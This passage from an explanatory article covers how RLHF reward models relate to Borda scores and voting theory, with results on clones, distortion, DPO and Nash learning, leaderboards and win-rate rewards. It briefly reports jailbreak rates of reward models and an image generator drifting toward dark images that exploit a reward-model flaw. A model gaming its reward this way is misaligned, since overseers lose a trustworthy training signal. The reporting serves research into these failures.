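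This works as a training signal because training needs only the differences within a group. But the eight win rates average one half however good the answers are, so the average reward cannot be used to tell whether the model is improving. Yang and colleagues therefore measure progress on a separate benchmark, where the model scored 32.1 before training, 46.3 after one pass through the training data and 50.6 after two.

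Even within one group, win rates are comparable only if all the answers face the same opponents. Comparing every pair takes 28 judgements for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces the number of judgements by choosing a few informative opponents for each answer as soon as it is finished. An answer's win rate then depends partly on which opponents were chosen, so the method instead uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each answer's strength, taking into account the strength of its opponents.

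## 2023 to 2026: the Borda score inside reward models trained on human comparisons

Chatbot developers collect the same kind of data as the learner in a dueling bandit problem. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Under ideal conditions, the reward model's scores put answers in exactly the same order as their Borda scores, although training never computes Borda scores.

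### Fitting rewards to choices

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y has a reward r(y), and the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

P(y≻z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a win probability of 0.5, a difference of 1.1 gives 0.75, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.90. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

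The training program adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty over all recorded choices, where the penalty for each choice is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The penalty is 0.29 if the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.75, and 1.39 if it gave that answer a probability of 0.25. Minimizing the total is equivalent to finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

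The formula assumes that a single set of rewards explains everybody's choices. No set of rewards can explain the three-action example from the first section. There, a beats b with probability 0.64 and b beats c with probability 0.90, so the formula would require a to beat c with probability 0.94. The actual probability is 0.60, so the fitted rewards can only approximate the three probabilities.

### Why the compromise follows Borda scores

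Suppose the data are unlimited, so that every win probability is known, and the program can choose each answer's reward freely. Suppose also that the two answers in a comparison are independent draws from one pool, in which answer z has the share w(z). The average penalty is then

L(r) = −Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y≻z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

summed over all ordered pairs. Raising r(y) slightly changes L at the rate

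w(y) · Σ w(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)],

where the sum runs over all z. At the minimum this rate is zero for every answer, so

Σ w(z) · P(y≻z) = Σ w(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's chance of beating an opponent drawn from the pool, with y against itself counted as a tie. This is a Borda score with weighted opponents. The right side is the fitted model's prediction of the same average, which depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher weighted Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof in this form.

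With equal shares for the three actions, the fitted rewards are 1.08 for a, 1.11 for b and 0 for c.

| | Actual | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| P(a≻b) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| P(a≻c) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| P(b≻c) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average for a | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average for b | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average for c | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fit gets every average right and every single contest wrong. It even predicts that b will narrowly beat a.

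The penalty may have no minimum. If an answer wins all its comparisons, raising its reward always lowers the penalty, so the reward grows without limit. Developers can prevent this by adding a small term, (λ/2)·r(y)², to the penalty for each answer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that with equal shares, each answer's average win rate then equals the predicted average plus λ·r(y). This sum still rises with r(y), so the ranking stays the same.

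Independent draws matter more, because the proof fails without them. If some pairs are compared more often than the answers' shares in the pool imply, each answer has its own mix of opponents, and the right side is no longer the same function for every answer.

### From Zermelo to chatbots

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank players in tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the win probabilities come from the formula. Under that assumption, the link to Borda scores is unremarkable, because an answer with a higher reward does better against every opponent, so almost any rule would rank it higher.

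The result is more informative when the formula is wrong. Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova proved in 2009 that the fitted order matches Borda's for voters with arbitrary rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to RLHF. They studied hidden context, their term for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

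In their illustration, a company trains an assistant for college applicants, and most of its customers have high incomes. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, is very valuable to a few users and a small nuisance to the rest. Suppose it is worth 10 to a fifth of the users and −1 to the others. Its average value is then 1.2, but it wins only 20% of comparisons against an answer worth 0 to everyone, so the reward model ranks it lower.

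Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores and average utility can rank answers differently even if the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. If the level numbers in the three-action example are utilities, the averages of 3.8, 3.7 and 3.0 agree with all three majorities, but b gets the highest reward. They explain that a Borda score replaces each person's utility for an answer with its percentile in that person's ranking of all the answers, then averages the percentiles, so extreme likes and dislikes count for less. The two orders do match if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer.

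Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons do not, in general, contain enough information to recover the order of average utilities, so a better fitting procedure cannot always remove the difference. They propose detecting the problem by estimating a distribution of rewards for each answer, which is wide where annotators seem to apply different standards.

They tested this on a public dataset in which half the annotators' choices concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. A "jailbreak" is a prompt written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts when trained on the helpfulness data alone, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 25.1% when trained on both. The model trained only on harmlessness data judged helpfulness no better than chance, with an accuracy of 49.5%.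 With the combined data, ranking answers by a pessimistic value from the estimated distribution, instead of by a single reward, lowered the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### The pool decides close contests

In Borda's elections every rival counted equally. In a reward model, an opponent counts in proportion to how often it turns up in the comparisons. For the three actions, the weighted scores differ by

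B(b) − B(a) = 0.30·w(c) − 0.14·[w(a) + w(b)].

Action b comes first if c makes up more than 31.8% of the pool, and a comes first if c makes up less. With three equal shares, c has 33.3%, so b wins. Adding one exact copy of any action changes these shares, as shown in the table, which gives ordinary Borda scores with each copy counted as a separate rival.

| Pool | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
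|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.620 | 0.630 | 0.250 |
| a twice, b, c | 0.580 | 0.540 | 0.300 |
| a, b twice, c | 0.627 | 0.587 | 0.200 |
| a, b, c twice | 0.613 | 0.720 | 0.333 |

Adding a copy of b makes a the winner. The copy ties with b, which lowers b's average, while a gains another opponent that it beats 64% of the time. A copy of a has the same effect on the order, because b does badly against both versions. Only a copy of c helps b. Arrow's independence condition forbids this kind of dependence on other alternatives. The dependence matters in practice because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of a few answers, so the number of versions of an answer reflects the model that wrote them more than what people want.

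The second stage of RLHF can enlarge the effect. It rewards high scores but charges the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old answer probabilities. If τ is the size of that charge, the best the chatbot can do is to make each answer's probability proportional to

(original probability) · e^(r(y)/τ).

The fitted reward of a is 0.03 below b's before the copy is added and 0.13 above it afterwards. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a against b by 0.75 without the copy and by 3.8 with it.

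According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This discards the size of each majority and leads to Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. Copeland's rule ranks answers by the number of rivals they beat, and would put action a first for any pool that included all three actions.

### Training that ignores copies

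Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang turn resistance to copies into a condition on the rewards. Each answer is a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. A procedure is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one

- gives the two answers rewards that differ by at most δ, and
- changes the reward of every answer already in the pool by at most δ.

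The condition applies to data that reproduce the true win probabilities, so it does not forbid learning from new evidence. The standard fit fails it. Their replacement gives every answer a weight w(y), the share of the whole space that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the pool, and minimises

−Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y≻z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)².

This procedure is robust if annotators' rewards change only gradually across the space. The rewards now rank answers by their average win rate against opponents weighted by w. The penalty on large rewards needs the same weights. Without them, it would pull the rewards of answers with many near copies towards zero more strongly than those of isolated answers, which could change the ranking.

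*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* illustrates the weights with a square and three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer at (0.9, 1) gives it a weight of 0.395, taken mostly from its neighbour at (1, 1), which drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, and the other two weights barely change. In the three-action example, b and an exact copy would share b's weight, so b would stay in first place.

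The paper also includes a small experiment in which OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions of art did after the experimenters added near copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same averages before and after. Procaccia and his co-authors built this case to show the problem, and they say it does not indicate how common the problem is.

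The weights also depend on how the designer measures similarity. An answer far from all the others represents a large region, so it gets a large weight as an opponent even if no one would ever write it. In the three-action example, b wins if c's region covers more than 31.8% of the space. Like the number of copies, that share doesn't measure people's preferences.

Where annotators rank the whole list, the weights can come from the ballots instead. If each opponent is weighted by its share of first places, an exact copy splits the original's first places and their combined weight stays the same, so no measure of similarity is needed. These weights can also change the result when there are no copies. In the 21-voter election from the first section, nobody ranks D first, so D stops counting as an opponent. B loses the credit for beating D by 21 votes to 0, and C, the Condorcet winner, moves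 ahead of B by 0.55 to 0.54. The weights therefore discard the evidence that distinguishes Borda's rule from other voting rules, and they cannot be computed from a table of separate pairwise choices.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

If every annotator prefers x to y, then x has the higher Borda score. Any annotator who ranks y above a third answer also ranks x above it, so x does at least as well as y against every other answer, and it also beats y directly. A reward model that can set each answer's score independently will also score x above y. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so this guarantee can fail.

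In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this for reward models that take a weighted sum of fixed features. Their example has two features and three answers: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority of annotators rank the answers by the sum of the features, which gives a, b, c. The others rank them by the first feature, lowest first, which gives c, b, a.

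The same majority wins all three comparisons, so the best fit makes the reward gap between a and b equal to the gap between b and c. If the reward is θ₁ times the first feature plus θ₂ times the second, the gaps are θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂. They are equal only if θ₂ = 0, so the second feature has no effect on the fitted reward.

Both the majority and the minority prefer a fourth answer, c′ = (−0.01, 0.02), to c. The majority prefers it because its features add up to 0.01 instead of 0, and the minority because its first feature is lower. The model's score depends only on the first feature and rises with it, so the model ranks c′ below c. Adding an answer changes the fit a little, so Ge and colleagues add a close copy of each of the first three answers and show that the weights hardly change if the copies are close enough.

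Their theorem covers a wide family of penalties besides Bradley and Terry's. They also show that with such features, no rule based only on which answer wins each majority vote can respect every unanimous preference. They design a rule that does, but it searches over rankings instead of minimising a penalty, so it does not fit easily into existing training programs.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model need not solve the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree d, they construct a failure with three annotators and d(d+1) + 2 answers (eight for quadratic functions). They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. In each case, they construct the example after fixing the form of the model, so the results do not rule out a model flexible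 enough for one particular list of answers.

They explain the failure as a tradeoff among comparisons. When annotators disagree about a comparison, a large reward difference is heavily penalized, because some annotators will have preferred the lower-scored answer. This limits the reward differences the fit can use, so it reserves them for comparisons that are frequent or involve very different answers. The model can get a unanimous preference between two nearly identical answers wrong because doing so adds almost nothing to the total penalty.

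The failure is also less alarming because the known examples involve answers that hardly differ, and unanimity is rare with many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, each applied to every pair. An answer that is better by all the principles should then get the higher reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they recover the guarantee under additional assumptions if the feature differences between compared answers point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. This suggests choosing the comparisons carefully, though real datasets are far from that ideal.

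### Distortion

Another test of a rule is how much average utility it can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any answer could achieve and the average utility of the answer the rule selects. It is 1 if the rule always selects an answer with the highest average utility, and at a distortion of 5 the selected answer may have only a fifth of that utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β·[u(x) − u(y)]), where β measures how consistently users choose. A user picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 about 73% of the time when β = 1, and about 99% of the time when β = 5. Users may have entirely different utilities, and the rule receives an unlimited number of comparisons with no information about who made them.

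Some loss is then unavoidable. Take β = 5 and suppose that 2.5% of users value answer x at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value x at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The strong preferences of the few and the weak preferences of the many balance almost exactly, so every win probability is one half. The average utility of x is 2.5 times that of any other answer, but nothing in the data distinguishes x. With many answers and one comparison per user, no rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below

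D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D² for Borda's rule, which holds for any opponent pool in which every answer has some share. They also show that the true figure is at least about β when β is large. This left a wide gap between the two bounds, since D² grows with the square of β.

In February 2026, Alipour and Goyal narrowed it with an upper bound of 2D in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. They assume that opponents count equally, that β is at least 1, and that each of a very large number of voters submits a complete ranking. The rankings come from the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter fills the places from the top, picking each remaining alternative with probability proportional to e^(β·u). This model gives the same pairwise probabilities as before.

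| | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible guarantee, D | 1.08 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Borda, 2025 upper bound, D² | 1.17 | 6.42 | 25.0 |
| Borda, 2026 upper bound, 2D | 2.16 | 5.07 | 10.0 |

The newer bound, 2D, is tighter than D² only when β exceeds about 3.8. Below that, D² remains the better guarantee. For large β, the newer bound is nearly the best possible, because 2D is close to β, which Borda's rule can actually reach.

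Alipour and Goyal obtain the same upper bound for Copeland's rule. Plurality has a much worse distortion, which can grow as fast as e^β when there are enough candidates. In the older theory, where voters always rank by their true utilities, plurality looked better than Borda's rule, whose distortion was infinite. Noise reverses the comparison because noisy votes reveal a little about how much voters care.

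### Lotteries instead of winners

One rule attains the lowest possible distortion by choosing a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other answer or lottery beats it more than half the time on average. When there is a strict Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a probability of 1, so the rule would select action *a* in the three-action example. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several answers.

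For the cycle of actions 1, 2 and 3 in the previous section, the maximal lottery gives probabilities of 1/11, 5/11 and 5/11. Action 2 has the lowest Borda score but gets almost half the probability because it beats action 3, the strongest opponent of action 1.

The proof of the distortion bound is short. Write U(x) for the average utility of x and L for the slope of σ at zero, which is 1/4. Let ℓ be the average slope between 0 and β, [σ(β) − ½]/β. Since ℓ is at most L and utilities are never negative, every pair satisfies

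P(x≻y) − ½ ≤ β · [L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)].

A maximal lottery has at least an even chance of beating the answer with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero when x is drawn from the lottery and y is that best answer. The best answer's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ = D times the lottery's. The 2025 proof for Borda's rule uses the inequality twice, which gives D².

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a chatbot. It trains the chatbot, without fitting rewards, to produce answers that people prefer to those of any competing version, usually by having it compete against itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion stays at D even when a limit on the KL divergence keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. Distortion is then measured against the best chatbot within the same limit.

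RLHF has no such protection. In the paper's example, c is the best answer and makes up most of the comparison pool, but the original chatbot almost never produces it. Because training can change the chatbot only a limited amount, it can only choose between a and b. Suppose β = 10 and all but 0.03% of users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while the rest value only b. Users prefer a to b 73% of the time, but b does slightly better than a against c because its few supporters almost always choose it. If c is at least about 3,200 times as common in the pool as a and b together, b gets a higher reward than a. The chatbot then learns to produce b, although a has over 300 times b's average utility.

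The loss in such cases grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the answers in a comparison are not independent draws. The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the chatbot can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when both sets of answers come from the same source, which is a more natural way to collect data.

### What one more voter can do

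In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) study how the trained chatbot responds to changes in the votes, whereas distortion concerns the worst case for average utility. They compare Nash learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a reward model. In theory, DPO arrives at the same answer probabilities as RLHF. The benchmark is a Borda rule that multiplies each original probability by e^(η·points), where η is a fixed positive number.

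| Axiom | Borda benchmark | DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: moving an answer up on a ballot never lowers its probability | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies only if τ is large enough |
| Positive involvement: a new voter who ranks an answer first never lowers its probability | Satisfies | Violates | Violates |
| Commutativity: training on two groups' votes in either order gives the same result | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |

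For Nash learning, τ must be at least 1/8 if every voter ranks the answers, and at least 3/8 if voters may give arbitrary pairwise judgements. The experimental results in the original paper on Nash learning are for τ = 0.008, far below both thresholds.

DPO's failure is more surprising because DPO is linked to Borda scores. A new voter who ranks x first gives x more points than any other answer, so x must gain under the Borda benchmark. But fitted rewards match only the order of the Borda scores, not the distances between them, and DPO's probabilities depend on the distances. The new ballot also changes how the other answers compare with one another, which can raise a rival's reward by more than x's. Fitted rewards therefore don't add up across groups of voters, as Marchant's theorem on score differences requires, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

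CoVal is an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of votes, each on four chatbot answers and from about 17 people on average. Holliday and colleagues found a case in it where adding a voter who ranked an answer first cut that answer's probability from 0.87 to 0.27. They used DPO's default setting and a real language model's original probabilities, which were about 10⁻¹⁴ for that answer and almost 1 for another. With such extreme starting probabilities, a small change in the rewards can decide which answer wins. They found only negligible violations for DPO when all four answers started with equal probabilities.

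They also counted violations in the sets of votes where a single voter could change some answer's probability by at least 0.01. There were between 13 and 332 such sets out of 1,399, depending on the axiom and settings. DPO violated involvement in 14–20% of them at its default setting. Nash learning violated monotonicity in about 5% at τ = 0.01 and in none at τ = 0.1. It depended on the order of training more often, as at least 18–21% of all 1,399 sets could be divided into two groups for which the order mattered at τ = 0.01. In one case, reversing the order changed which answer was almost sure to be given.

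These calculations treat each answer as unrelated to the others, but training a real chatbot on one answer also affects similar ones. Holliday and colleagues therefore trained several language models to test the predictions. DPO behaved almost exactly as predicted. Nash learning did too in most cases, but it sometimes failed to find a popular answer that had a very low probability under the initial model.

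The paper offers developers a simple way to get Borda's behaviour without this side effect. An existing method, offline IPO, already yields the Borda benchmark when all annotators rank all the answers, with η set by the numbers of answers and annotators. A modified version, Borda-IPO, computes the answers' points in one pass over the data and trains the chatbot to match the differences between those points.

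### Borda scores on leaderboards

Public leaderboards such as LM Arena rank language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' choices between two models' answers. Gölz and colleagues point out that their results for RLHF also apply to these leaderboards. LM Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the weight given to each opponent depends on how the site schedules comparisons.

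In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the score before the statistical model. One of their options is the Borda score, computed for each prompt with equal weight for every opponent and then averaged over all prompts. This score has a meaning even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. They average each win probability over both orders in which a user might see the two answers, so a habit of favouring the first answer does not help any particular model.

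Estimating the score requires a prediction for every pair of models on every prompt, including pairs that no person has judged. Frauen and colleagues let any machine-learning method, or another language model acting as judge, make these predictions, and then use human judgements to correct the errors. The correction allows valid confidence intervals even if the judge is biased. The method assumes that every pair has some chance of being shown and that, for a given prompt, the choice of pairs does not depend on what the verdict would be. It removes the influence of how often each pair is shown, but the score still depends on which models are on the list.

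### Win rates as training rewards

Some recent methods use the Borda score itself as the reward. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Two examples are Tournament-GRPO, from the previous section, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which applies the idea to image generators.

One test in the paper separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of using a better judge. The experimenters took an existing reward model that scores one image at a time, compared the scores of each pair of images in a group, and trained the generator on the resulting win rates. When trained on the raw scores, the generator had drifted towards dark images that the reward model scored too highly. Converting the same scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift.

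For example, suppose four images score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.90, and the last exploits a flaw in the reward model. Subtracting the average leaves only the last image with a positive reward, so training reinforces only the flaw. If the scores are replaced with win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, subtracting the average gives the third image a positive reward too and limits the last one's advantage. The last image still ranks first, so win rates can slow this kind of exploitation but cannot identify it.

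The win rates in a group have a fixed average, so no change in the chatbot can raise its average reward, and the true gradient of that average is zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes how GRPO still moves towards the winning answers, because it treats each answer's win rate as if it were a fixed reward. The training is therefore a contest between the chatbot's own answers and does not maximise a fixed quantity.

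In this contest the opponents' weights change as the chatbot learns, because it generates all the answers in a group itself. Suppose it starts by producing a, b and c equally often. Answer b has the highest expected win rate at first because of its record against c. But training makes c rarer, and once c's share falls below 31.8%, a has a higher expected win rate than b. If training keeps shifting probability towards the answers with higher win rates, a eventually becomes the dominant answer. A reward model fitted once to the original pool would have kept b in first place.
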